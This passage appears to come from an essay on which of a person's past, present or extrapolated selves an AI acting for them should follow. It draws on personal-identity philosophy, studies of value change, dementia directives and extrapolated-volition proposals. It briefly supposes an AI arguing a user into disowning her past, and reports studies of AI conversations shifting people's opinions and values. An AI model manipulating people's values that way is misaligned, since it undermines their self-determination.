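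Parfit doesn't argue that anyone has to care less about their later self. One could reply that in actual lives there is always enough connectedness for equal concern to make sense. He also suggests that making one's old age much worse for a small benefit now may be morally wrong even if it isn't irrational. So if Ana at 62 doesn't care how she will live at 75, that may not be irrational, but it doesn't give an AI permission to use up the money she will need.

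A designer also cannot determine from continuity or connectedness which of Ana's slices should decide. Continuity holds equally between all of them. Connectedness is symmetric, like distance, so Ana at 45 is as close to Ana at 62 as Ana at 62 is to her. Each slice is closest to itself, so if we choose the slice closest to Ana at 62, we will always choose Ana at 62. Connectedness could still serve as a weight when several slices share a decision, but the designer must first decide which slice to measure from.

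Paul (2016) argues in *The Subjectively Enduring Self* that a person's inside view of her past and future selves reaches only a short way. People imagine themselves thirty seconds from now through their own eyes, but they tend to picture themselves in the distant future from outside. They can sometimes overcome this, as when the taste of a cookie brings back a childhood afternoon. But small changes add up, and a major experience such as having a first child can make a later point of view impossible to imagine beforehand. Ana at 62 may therefore have no inside view of Ana at 75 that a relative or an AI lacks, and may speak for her much as a well-informed sister would.

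Weak connectedness can even support opposite conclusions about authority. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

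She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is gone. Yet Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, not later ones. If we accept both ideas and regard Ana at 62 as a new self, she is not bound by the plan she made at 45. But if at 45 she asked her brother to protect the reserve, she cannot release him now. Parfit says only that weak connections between earlier and later selves make such claims more plausible. The claims don't follow from his account of identity, and we could consistently believe that later selves inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents.

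### Bodies, life stories and beliefs about oneself

Perhaps the trouble comes from looking for identity in psychology. Eric Olson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on personal identity, is among those who defend animalism, the view that we are biological organisms. An organism can survive without psychological continuity, and each of us was once a foetus with no mental life.

Animalists have a strong argument against psychological accounts. Suppose Ana is not the human animal in her chair. The animal has her brain and behaves exactly as she does, so it apparently thinks her thoughts too, which would mean there are two thinkers in the chair. Defenders of psychological accounts reply that if surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, most people would expect her to go with it, while the animal would stay behind without a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus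 about what kind of thing we are.

A designer doesn't need to wait for an agreed theory of personal identity. According to animalism, Ana is the same individual at 45, 62 and 75, as well as in the womb and in a permanent coma. A foetus cannot decide anything, so being the same individual is not enough to be entitled to decide. Continuity theories face the same problem, because an unbroken chain links Ana at four to the adult. If the four-year-old wanted to spend all of Ana's money on ponies, that wouldn't settle how to spend it. Being the same person isn't necessary for deciding either, because trustees and legal guardians decide for other people.

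Identity does explain why Ana's old plans count at all when a stranger's don't. They are plans for her own life and money. Even this modest role is disputed. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Olson and David Shoemaker consider being the same individual over time irrelevant to moral responsibility and to concern for oneself, but argues that any account of identity has ethical implications. Even if Gurba is right, the brother's argument still needs a premise about why this particular slice should decide. Doctors and philosophers disagree about the same premise when a patient with dementia contradicts an earlier directive.

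One candidate for the premise is the ability to run one's own life. Savage (2023), in *What Matters in Survival*, starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user endless pleasant illusions. The user's psychology remains intact, yet many people recoil at entering the machine. Savage concludes that continuity leaves out self-determination, which requires true beliefs about the world and the ability to act on them. An AI could similarly preserve all of Ana's memories and desires while making all her decisions for her. On Savage's view, whether depression has left Ana able to direct her life at 62 would matter more than her distance from 45. However, the argument won't persuade anyone who would happily enter the machine.

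Other philosophers hold narrative views, which Schechtman (2011) describes in *Personal identity*. On these views, a person's life has the unity of a story. This captures something that counting links leaves out, since a plan can be central to a life even if few memories of making it survive. But the story changes depending on who tells it. At 45, Ana would call the reserve her life's work. At 62 she might describe it as a foolish scheme that she has dropped, and at 75 as an early attempt to leave something to her family. To choose among these versions, we have to choose a narrator, which again raises the question of which self should do the evaluating.

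Perhaps Ana can settle for herself when she begins and ends. In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs proposes that wherever there is a person, there are many overlapping things that share the same thoughts but begin and end at different times. One might last from Ana's birth to her death, and another might begin on her fiftieth birthday. Her beliefs help determine which of these things she refers to when she thinks "I", though they don't create any of them.

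Kovacs discusses a man who commits a terrible crime and later sincerely believes he never did. If he still hides from the police and feels he owes the victims something, he is the criminal and is deceiving himself. If he has disowned his past so completely that he goes to the police to report the crime as a witness, he may be a different person. Ana has not disowned her past. When she says at 62 that she used to want a reserve, she treats the earlier wish as her own and disagrees with it, which people can do without becoming someone else.

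The proposal would also be risky as a rule for an AI. Kovacs excludes beliefs that rest on misleading evidence, so an AI could not move Ana's boundaries by implanting false memories. But he does not count philosophical arguments as misleading evidence, so an AI that argued her into disowning everything before age 50 might change who she is.

### How much values and personality change

How much this matters depends on how much people's values change over decades. Many studies compare older and younger people at a single date, and they find that older people, on average, care more about security and tradition and less about power and success. But *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) points out that such a comparison can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different generation. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly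 to do that, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* finds only a handful of studies that have, most covering three years or less.

These studies generally use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into four groups: self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change, and conservation (security, tradition and conformity). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses two German surveys, one from 1999 to 2017 and the other from 1990 to 2016. As people aged, self-transcendence and conservation became more important to them and self-enhancement less so. Openness to change rose and fell in one analysis and declined overall in another.

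Two studies of the same Dutch panel reach different conclusions about whose values change. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. They found clear differences between generations, with most of the change among Millennials, the youngest group, and none in the oldest generation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. It reports that there were few generational differences and that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood. The samples and statistical models differ, so a designer shouldn't assume that Ana's values had settled by 45.

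Ana's change might not show up in these surveys. Schwartz's self-transcendence group includes both protecting nature and caring for the people close to you. If she goes from wanting a nature reserve to wanting a home near her family, her score for the group could stay the same even though her plans for the money have changed.

Personality studies usually report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two dates. This correlation can be 1 even if everyone has changed, because it measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose three friends rate the importance of money at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and ten years later at 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, but all three care much more about money than they used to.

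Real data show the same gap. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.56 between first-year and sixth-year scores across five traits. For agreeableness, the correlation was 0.50, and the average score rose by 0.72 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the students' scores are spread). In *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a study of Spanish teenagers between the ages of 12 and 15, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.45, while the average score fell from 82.1 to 70.5, or 0.81 standard deviations.

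A steady average can be just as misleading. The Spanish teenagers' average neuroticism hardly moved, from 54.3 to 55.1, but the correlation was only 0.42, so many of them must have moved up or down relative to the others. If scores are equally spread at both dates and the correlation is r, the standard deviation of individual changes is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the scores. The medical students' average extraversion was almost the same after six years, with a correlation of 0.55, so the standard deviation of their individual changes was about 0.95 times that of the scores. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of the students moved by more than that in one direction or the other.

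Part of this movement is noise, since people fill in questionnaires slightly differently each time, as with the kidney patients. Both groups were also young, and personality tends to be steadier in middle age. But over most of a lifetime, even the ranking can largely disappear. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) began with 1,208 Scottish children whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at about 14. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics, but a more complex model that allowed for differences between raters showed some stability in how steady their moods were. Teachers and friends may judge people by different standards, and those who agreed to take part at 77 may not be typical of the rest.

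A designer can't infer from these coefficients whether Ana kept a particular value. To judge that, the AI needs evidence from more than one date about her and the subject of the decision. General opinions may be a less direct guide than values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values and social attitudes were both fairly stable, and that values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse.

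### Which changes people treat as a change of person

Parfit doesn't give moral character special weight in his count, but most people do. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine changes to someone's mind, such as a pill permanently altering one trait. Participants thought that losing or gaining a moral trait would change who the person was more than a change in memory, perception or desires would.

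Strohminger and Nichols then studied real illness in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They questioned relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour, and with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. Moral change was the main predictor of reported identity change, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. If ordinary judgement is any guide, it matters whether Ana at 45 saw the reserve as a duty to the natural world or as a pleasant retirement project.

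There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that when people call someone "a different person", they usually mean that the person's qualities have changed, not that one individual has replaced another. A wife who says her husband is no longer the man she married is still talking about her husband. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more likely to say a man had become someone else when he turned from kind to cruel than when he turned from cruel to kind. An AI that relied on such judgements could dismiss changes observers dislike as a loss of self and accept those they approve of as growth.

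Other experiments test whether people discount their future in the way Parfit considers permissible. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips reported in 2010 that people discounted delayed rewards more over periods in which they expected their connectedness to fall more. In a later study by Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, students about to graduate read that identity either changes a lot at that age or stays much the same. Those who read about change were more willing to take a smaller reward sooner. But in 2003 Shane Frederick had found no relation between how similar people felt to their future selves and how patient they were, so the link may depend on how researchers measure it.

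If the link is real, it affects what an AI does when the AI scores outcomes by the values a person holds at a single moment. Depression may leave Ana at 62 feeling that the woman she will be at 75 has nothing to do with her. An AI that judged outcomes by Ana's values at 62 would then set aside less money for her old age.

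## Going back to an earlier, healthier point

If Ana has lost interest in the reserve only because she is depressed, a designer may want the AI to start from her as she was before the illness. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient with dementia contradicts instructions she wrote years earlier. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such patients since the 1980s, and researchers have measured how well relatives predict what a patient would have wanted.

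Other conditions could justify an earlier anchor date. A gambler may ask for his savings in the middle of a binge. A woman whose husband reads her messages may write only what he wants to see, so her messages are poor evidence of her values even though her mind is working well. A healthy person may have picked up opinions from years of talking to other companies' AI systems.

Often the AI can do something simpler. It can find a way to ask the frightened wife in private. It can encourage Ana to see a doctor and leave her savings alone until she is well enough to say what she thinks of the reserve. An earlier anchor date is for cases where the person won't recover or the decision can't wait. If the land Ana had chosen goes on sale next month, waiting for her to recover may mean losing it.

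### Moving the date

The designer first has to establish that Ana's illness changed this wish. Showing that she is ill isn't enough, because depressed people also change their minds for good reasons. She might have dropped the reserve because the site had flooded twice.

The next step is to find the last slice before the illness. Ana fell ill at 60 and still meant to build the reserve at 58, so starting from 45 would discard about fifteen healthy years. But depression often comes on gradually, and she may have been losing heart for months before anyone noticed. A margin of a year would put the starting point at 59.

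The designer must then check what evidence survives from that date. If almost nothing survives from age 59 but Ana wrote a detailed plan at 57, 57 may be the better starting point, unless something suggests she changed her mind in between.

Finally, the AI has to add what Ana has learned since then. At 59, she doesn't know that land prices have doubled or that her brother now needs care. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) proposes a method for patients with dementia. We imagine the person just before the impairment began, show her the life she leads now, including what she now cares about, and ask what she would want if she were about to take her later self's place. This lets the earlier self decide, which Franklin-Hall accepts because only the unimpaired person can consider both points of view. But the earlier self may change her mind when she sees what living with dementia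 is like, since people often guess wrong about that in advance.

Ana's values would come from age 59 and the facts from age 62. Running the model forward would take her through the depression again, so the AI has to tell the modelled Ana about those three years without making her live through them.

### What counts as healthy

A doctor would probably start with decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information and use it to decide. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Dworkin (1986) points out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that a patient who can't manage complicated business affairs may still be able to decide whether to live at home or in an institution. Ana can read a bank statement and knows what the reserve would cost, so she might well pass, and the test would miss her depression. It can also fail people who are merely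 old. A woman of 88 who can no longer follow the rules of her pension may still know that she wants to live near her grandchildren.

We could instead require that the person not be ill. That rules out Ana at 62, but it may also rule out a recent widower who sleeps badly, eats little and has lost interest in his old plans. In its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association generally advised doctors not to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a bereavement, until it dropped that exception in 2013. An AI that relied on the manual could have treated a widower with the same symptoms as healthy in 2012 but ill in 2014. If it treated him as ill, it might restore plans that he had made for two people and has good reason to abandon.

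Asking people whether they endorse their own values works poorly in cases of religious conversion. A woman who finds God at 50 will say she finally sees clearly, but at 40 she would have said such a person had lost her mind. Franklin-Hall, following Parfit, notes that anyone whose fundamental values change must think the new ones better justified. People therefore tend to approve of their current values, and Ana at 62 may say she has stopped fooling herself about the reserve. Asking is more useful with an addict who hates his craving, but not with one who has made peace with it.

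Testing for outside manipulation works well for the woman with the controlling husband, but it doesn't help with Ana, because nobody made her depressed. The test could also count a conversion as damage if a gifted preacher brought it about, but not if the convert had read the same arguments alone. Everyone gets values from parents, teachers and friends, so we would first have to agree on which kinds of influence are manipulation. People who dislike a conversion will rarely agree with the convert on whether it involved manipulation.

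Franklin-Hall offers a better test, which is whether the person can still understand and appreciate why they held the old value. If they can, they are answerable for giving it up, even if they just drifted away from it, and their current view replaces the old one. If they have lost that ability, the old value remains their last real judgment and should still count. The convert passes because she can explain what she used to believe and why she stopped. So does Don, Franklin-Hall's example of a confirmed bachelor who has become a contented husband and father. He is no longer drawn to his old life but can see what attracted him to it.

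Mr O'Connor is a harder case. He was deeply religious and thought it wrong to refuse lifesaving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease then weakened his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his beliefs faded. He is now grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. His grief is no reason to discount what he says. But if he can no longer understand his old faith, he never really gave it up, and Franklin-Hall would give it some weight alongside his present wish.

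Franklin-Hall's test covers emotional capacities as well as understanding, so it could apply to depression too. Ana can probably explain why the reserve mattered to her, but a doctor would have to judge whether she can still care about it. A bereaved person may feel just as numb for a time, so the test could mistake grief for lasting damage if a doctor applied it too early.

Another advantage of the test is that it deals with one value at a time. The AI could use the view of the reserve that Ana held at 59 and still rely on Ana at 62 to show whom she trusts, what she likes to eat and how much company she wants.

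### Who chooses the date

Whoever applies these tests can often predict who will benefit from the result. Suppose Ana's brother will inherit whatever she doesn't spend. Her savings stay in the bank if the AI starts from her values at 62, but go to the reserve if it starts from her values at 59. Her brother would therefore have a reason to insist that she is well.

A court case from 1980 illustrates the danger. Earle Spring was 78, senile but conscious, and needed dialysis to live. A Massachusetts court allowed his wife and son to stop it under substituted judgement, because they said he would have wanted that. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, Dresser objects that the court's opinion contains no clear evidence of what Spring had wanted when competent. He had accepted dialysis when apparently still competent, and according to press reports, his nurses said he had told them he wanted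 to live. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (2004), Dresser reports the general criticism that relatives can use substituted judgement to pass off their own values as the patient's.

An AI company or a government would have the same opportunity with millions of people. A government that regarded its opponents as victims of foreign propaganda could tell the AI to start from the year before they began opposing the government. Carter makes a related point in *Still There*, which treats decisions about when to overrule a patient's directive as political because they concern the limits on powerful people and institutions.

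A designer can reduce the risk by setting the test before anyone knows who will benefit from it. The doctor who estimates when Ana's depression began should not be told which date leads to the reserve. Moving the date should also require stronger evidence than keeping it, and Ana should be able to contest the move while she is ill. These safeguards would not protect her from a company that could change the rules at any time.

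### Should the earlier self prevail?

Even if everyone agrees on the date, why should a person's earlier self overrule their present one? The best-known case is that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no particular order, and was one of the happiest people he had known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, before she became ill, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia.

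Dworkin thinks we should follow the person's earlier decisions. For him, the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives around their own convictions. People usually know best what is good for them, but that can't be the only reason to let them run their own lives, because we also let them smoke when they themselves think it is bad for them. In his view, people who can no longer shape their lives around their convictions have lost the capacity that autonomy protects, so their earlier decisions still apply.

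Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is in his right mind when he begs, we should give him the blood, because he has changed his decision. But if the accident that made him need a transfusion has also left him temporarily deranged, and we know he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thinks we should withhold it, because a deranged man can't revoke what he decided when he was competent. Dworkin accepts that the same reasoning would require doctors to let some dementia patients die while they plead to live, although he allows there may be other reasons, such as humanity, for treating them.

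He also argues from the patient's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests, which are interests in something you value coming about or continuing to exist. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Margo's critical interest in avoiding a life she considered undignified remains hers after she has forgotten it.

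Dresser's reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), starts from the patient's present interests. It argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients with dementia can still enjoy and take part in their lives. When healthy people judge which conditions would make life not worth living, they rely on the abilities and activities they value at the time. People who suffer setbacks often revise these judgements, and those who remain competent can change their instructions to match. Patients with dementia can't, so an old directive may work against interests they have acquired since writing it.

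Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that patients like Margo no longer have critical interests or any capacity for autonomy. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she distinguishes having values from being able to work out how to act on them, which Dworkin treats as a single ability. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organize a visit to her family but still believe that family matters, and think it would be a mistake to stop believing it. Other people can organize the visit for her. Jaworska thinks a patient's current values should guide decisions about her as long as she can still value things.

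Dworkin could answer that such values aren't really hers, as we might say of opinions someone expressed while on a hallucinogenic drug. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, constructs this reply but rejects it because it assumes that an authentic life has one coherent story, when illness, family tragedy and new experience disrupt everyone's story. Carter instead counts preferences as authentic if people are not alienated from them, and infers that Margo would want a painless treatment that saved her life.

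Franklin-Hall sees a problem with any view that gives all the authority to one self at a time. Ms Bell, who has dementia, used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family but now enjoys giving them to her neighbours. On Jaworska's view, her old wish doesn't count at 85, because she still cares about other things. But if she no longer cares about anything by 88, the old wish counts again, and we could have predicted this at 85. It seems more sensible to count the old wish throughout and weigh it against her present pleasure.

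Everyone so far has assumed that the patient is the same person who wrote the directive. Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if they were different people, and Dresser suggests that in some cases they may be. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock agree that nobody may run another person's life. But if dementia is so severe that the patient is no longer a person, they think the person who wrote the directive has something like a property right over the patient, as people have some say over their own corpses. The encyclopedia calls this controversial, since corpses feel nothing. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, argues that even if dementia produces a new individual, the earlier one's directive keeps some authority because the new individual lives in the earlier one's body.

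Ana at 62 is still a person, and she resembles the deranged Jehovah's Witness more than she resembles Margo, because she may recover and be appalled. But Dworkin's argument from autonomy applies only if she has lost the general ability to direct her life, and only if she made an actual decision in advance about the situation she is now in. Ana decided to build a reserve, but never decided what should happen if she became depressed and lost interest. Dworkin explicitly excludes guesses about what someone would have chosen, and a counterfactual model of her is such a guess, so under his argument the AI could use it only as evidence of what is good for her.

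### How accurate the guesses are

Doctors have relied on such guesses for decades. Researchers test them by describing a medical crisis, asking patients whether they would want treatment, and asking a relative or other surrogate to predict the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 of these studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates the patients had chosen predicted no better than those the law assigned, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

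The figures for dementia and similar conditions are much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In one study it covers, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher, so some kinds of conversation may help after all.

Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know what a particular patient wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four decisions about treating a stroke, and agreed 76.5% of the time on average. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been slightly more accurate. Patients were more evenly split on whether to join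 a clinical trial, and on that decision surrogates were right about half the time, no better than chance. An AI that predicts Ana's choices well may similarly have learned only what most people want.

One reason for the errors is that people assume others are like themselves. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict what their partners would choose. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves.

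These studies also test an easier task than the one Ana's AI faces. The patients were competent and could state their preferences at the time, but the AI has to reconstruct preferences from three years ago and then work out how new facts would have changed them.

Written instructions avoid the guesswork, but they go out of date. Early reviews found that people's end-of-life preferences were fairly stable, but the studies behind them had asked people only twice, a short time apart. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* reports that more recent studies, which asked people more often over longer periods, find that both goals and preferences change. It suggests that people expect their current preferences to last even when their health, mood or understanding of their illness changes. Most of this research is about particular treatments, and *Exploring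 older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that the participants were mostly white older adults in North America and Europe. The research may not tell us much about how long someone's plans for their savings last.

### Predicting patients with AI

A personalized patient preference predictor would be close to a working model of an earlier self. It would be a language model trained on a patient's own writing and other records, then asked what she would choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed the idea, acknowledged that nobody seemed to have built or tested one. Its evidence came from models built for related tasks, such as one trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works that gave convincing answers to new philosophical questions.

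*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that writing like a patient is a different task from predicting her medical choices. A model might reproduce Ana's jokes and favourite phrases and still be wrong about what she wants. The objection is weaker if her records contain remarks that bear on the decision, such as what she said about a friend's treatment. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* tries to answer other critics, who say that language models are not accurate enough for hospitals and change their answers when a question is reworded. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but even a better model can't recover a preference if the records contain no evidence of it.

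An earlier anchor date also complicates the training data. A predictor trained on everything Ana has ever written will blend her values from different ages, as an overlong window would. To model Ana at 59, developers would have to leave out everything later and then check the model against decisions she is known to have made at about that age.

Relatives may not accept the results. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors. But they wanted surrogates to keep the final decision, and some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

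### Going back to before AI

If AI systems have already shaped someone's values, the last healthy point might be just before their first conversation with a chatbot. Whether it is worth going back that far depends on how much such conversations change people and for how long.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, many of whom discussed a political issue with a language model. The conversations shifted their opinions, and in follow-up tests between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Most of the effect of one conversation therefore fades, but people who use an assistant every day have many conversations. If 40% of a shift survives each month and someone has a similar conversation monthly, the total effect levels off at about 1.7 times that of a single conversation.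 If part of each shift is permanent, the total keeps growing.

Those were opinions about policies, which may be easier to change than values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. This comes closer to values but doesn't measure whether they changed. About one conversation in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort someone's value judgements, for example because the person let the AI decide what was right. A person who has ten conversations a day would reach 2,100 in about seven months, but the risk is probably concentrated in certain people, so most users may never have such a conversation.

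Some of this influence is beneficial. The AI conversations that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories left them better informed. A model that starts from a date before those conversations would include the false beliefs, and the AI would have to correct them again. Many younger people also began using AI before they were adults. For someone who began using a chatbot for homework at 12, the model would have to start from their values as a child.

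### What an earlier date costs

An earlier starting point is more likely to avoid the damage, but the evidence is older and the model leaves out more of the person's life. Starting from age 59 leaves out three years of Ana's life, while starting from 45 leaves out seventeen. Her friends may remember what she was like at 59, and her emails from then probably survive, but most of the evidence from when she was 45 probably doesn't.

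The AI can make up for some of the lost years by telling the earlier Ana what has happened since. Suppose that at 52 she spent a summer volunteering at a small reserve and learned that isolated sites often lose their rarest birds. The AI can tell Ana at 45 this fact. But suppose she also learned that summer that she enjoyed showing children around more than she enjoyed the birds. Ana at 45 might not believe this, and even if she did, it might not change what she wanted. To include it, the AI would have to model her living through that summer, and if it does the same for everything else she learned from experience, it will end up with Ana at 59.

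## Projecting the person forward along a life without the AI

Stopping at 62 leaves out what Ana would have learned by 75, just as an earlier anchor date leaves out what she learned before she was 62. The AI can include the years after 62 by running its model forward along the no-AI path.

This matters more the longer the AI will be in charge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of ancient Greeks, who would have asked a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Anyone who can foresee that they would revise their instructions after more discussion has a reason not to be bound by the first version for a million years.

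But "what she would have come to value" can mean either the values Ana would in fact have developed or the values she would hold if she knew more and reasoned better.

### Prediction and idealisation

Arbital lists three ways to idealise a person: give them more knowledge, let them consider more arguments, and let them understand and control themselves better. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you bring the lemonade, because they would ask for it if they knew what was in the fridge. Someone who believes they want to ban green shoes out of goodness might change their mind after seeing how much of their motive is bitterness towards people who wear them.

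A predicted self gets no such help, and can be worse than the present one. Suppose that on the no-AI path a swindler takes a third of Ana's money when she is 66. By 75 she trusts nobody, and wants her savings locked away and her relatives kept at a distance. Even if this forecast is accurate, an AI that acted on it when Ana was 62 would cut her off from her family because of a fraud that will never happen with the AI looking after her accounts. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges a version of this problem. It compares people with how they would have developed without intervention, but concedes that this is not enough when their existing course involves addiction or violence.

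Arbital's theory handles such cases by tying what is right to the person's mind at one moment. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because "right" would still refer to what your present mind would conclude after more knowledge and reflection. By the same reasoning, the fraud doesn't make it right to shut out Ana's brother. This kind of idealisation keeps an anchor date and models how the person's views would change if they considered more arguments, not if they lived more years.

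The drawback is that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. Some images may change a person's mind by hijacking the brain, so the theory has to separate valid arguments from influences that merely persuade. It uses the standards the person would endorse, but this helps less when the person is ill. For example, Ana at 62 might endorse the standard that hopeful arguments are naive.

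### Two proposals for running a mind forward

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, set out the best-known idealising proposal. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would start from a readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of their mind, and work out how their wishes would develop.

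In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The AI concludes that he would want box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. When the AI models Fred with less hatred, that version of him is horrified by the plan, so the plan doesn't count as part of what Fred wants.

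Steve's case combines prediction with idealisation. The AI forecasts that Fred's wish to be a better person will deepen, then uses that wish to decide which of his other desires to weaken. Yudkowsky also says the AI should not model what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. People develop through contact with each other, so a model of Fred has to include the people he would meet.

The second proposal comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who tried to define a goal of this kind precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find the right goal instead of stating it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains that in Christiano's scheme, the designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and describes an environment in which the model will spend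 centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the model arrives at.

The definition is precise even though nobody could run the calculation. The number of primes below 2^(2^100) is also definite, and we can reason about it without counting them. The AI would similarly have to estimate what the brain would conclude. Christiano believed the scheme was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

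Neither proposal follows the no-AI path, although both start from a real person at a particular time:

| | Starts from | What the modelled person goes through | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | Ana at 62 | An ordinary life, with its luck and illnesses | A date the designer picks |
| Yudkowsky | Her mind as it now is | More knowledge, faster thought, growth among other people | Where the result becomes too unpredictable or too strange |
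| Christiano | Her brain when the data were collected | Centuries of thought in a designed environment | When the brain delivers a utility function |

### Does enough thinking lead to one answer?

Christiano's scheme would be safer if a brain given enough time would reach the same values in any reasonable environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* doubts this and gives hunger as an example. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like is also part of why people care about others who are hungry. Either way, the designer makes an ethical choice in setting a detail of the simulation.

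A model of Ana's brain at 62 would enter the room depressed. The designer could add a doctor, a garden or regular visits from her brother, and any of these might change what she thinks after three hundred years. Without such additions, she might spend those years growing more convinced that nothing is worth doing.

A similar doubt came up in 2025 on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which argues that an AI can be aligned with someone only by coming to contain something like a copy of their mind. The essay's author was not sure that even one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and guessed that this depends on the environment. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, raised the same worry about people's moral views. The commenter thought that people's basic norms largely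 don't determine these views, and that the competition for status around them shapes much of what the norms leave open. Some of those competitions may even make people want to protect their views from further reflection.

The right values may be so clear that every careful thinker eventually finds them, wherever they start. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on. We have little direct evidence either way, since nobody has lived long enough to reflect for three hundred years. But people who reflect for decades in different monasteries, parties and universities don't obviously converge, so a designer shouldn't assume that a modelled person would converge on the same values from different starting points.

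### Many possible lives

A plain forecast doesn't require anyone to design an environment, because Ana's actual circumstances at 62 supply one. But those circumstances could lead to many different lives. She might run into an old colleague on a train and start planning the reserve again, or she might miss the train and never think of the reserve again.

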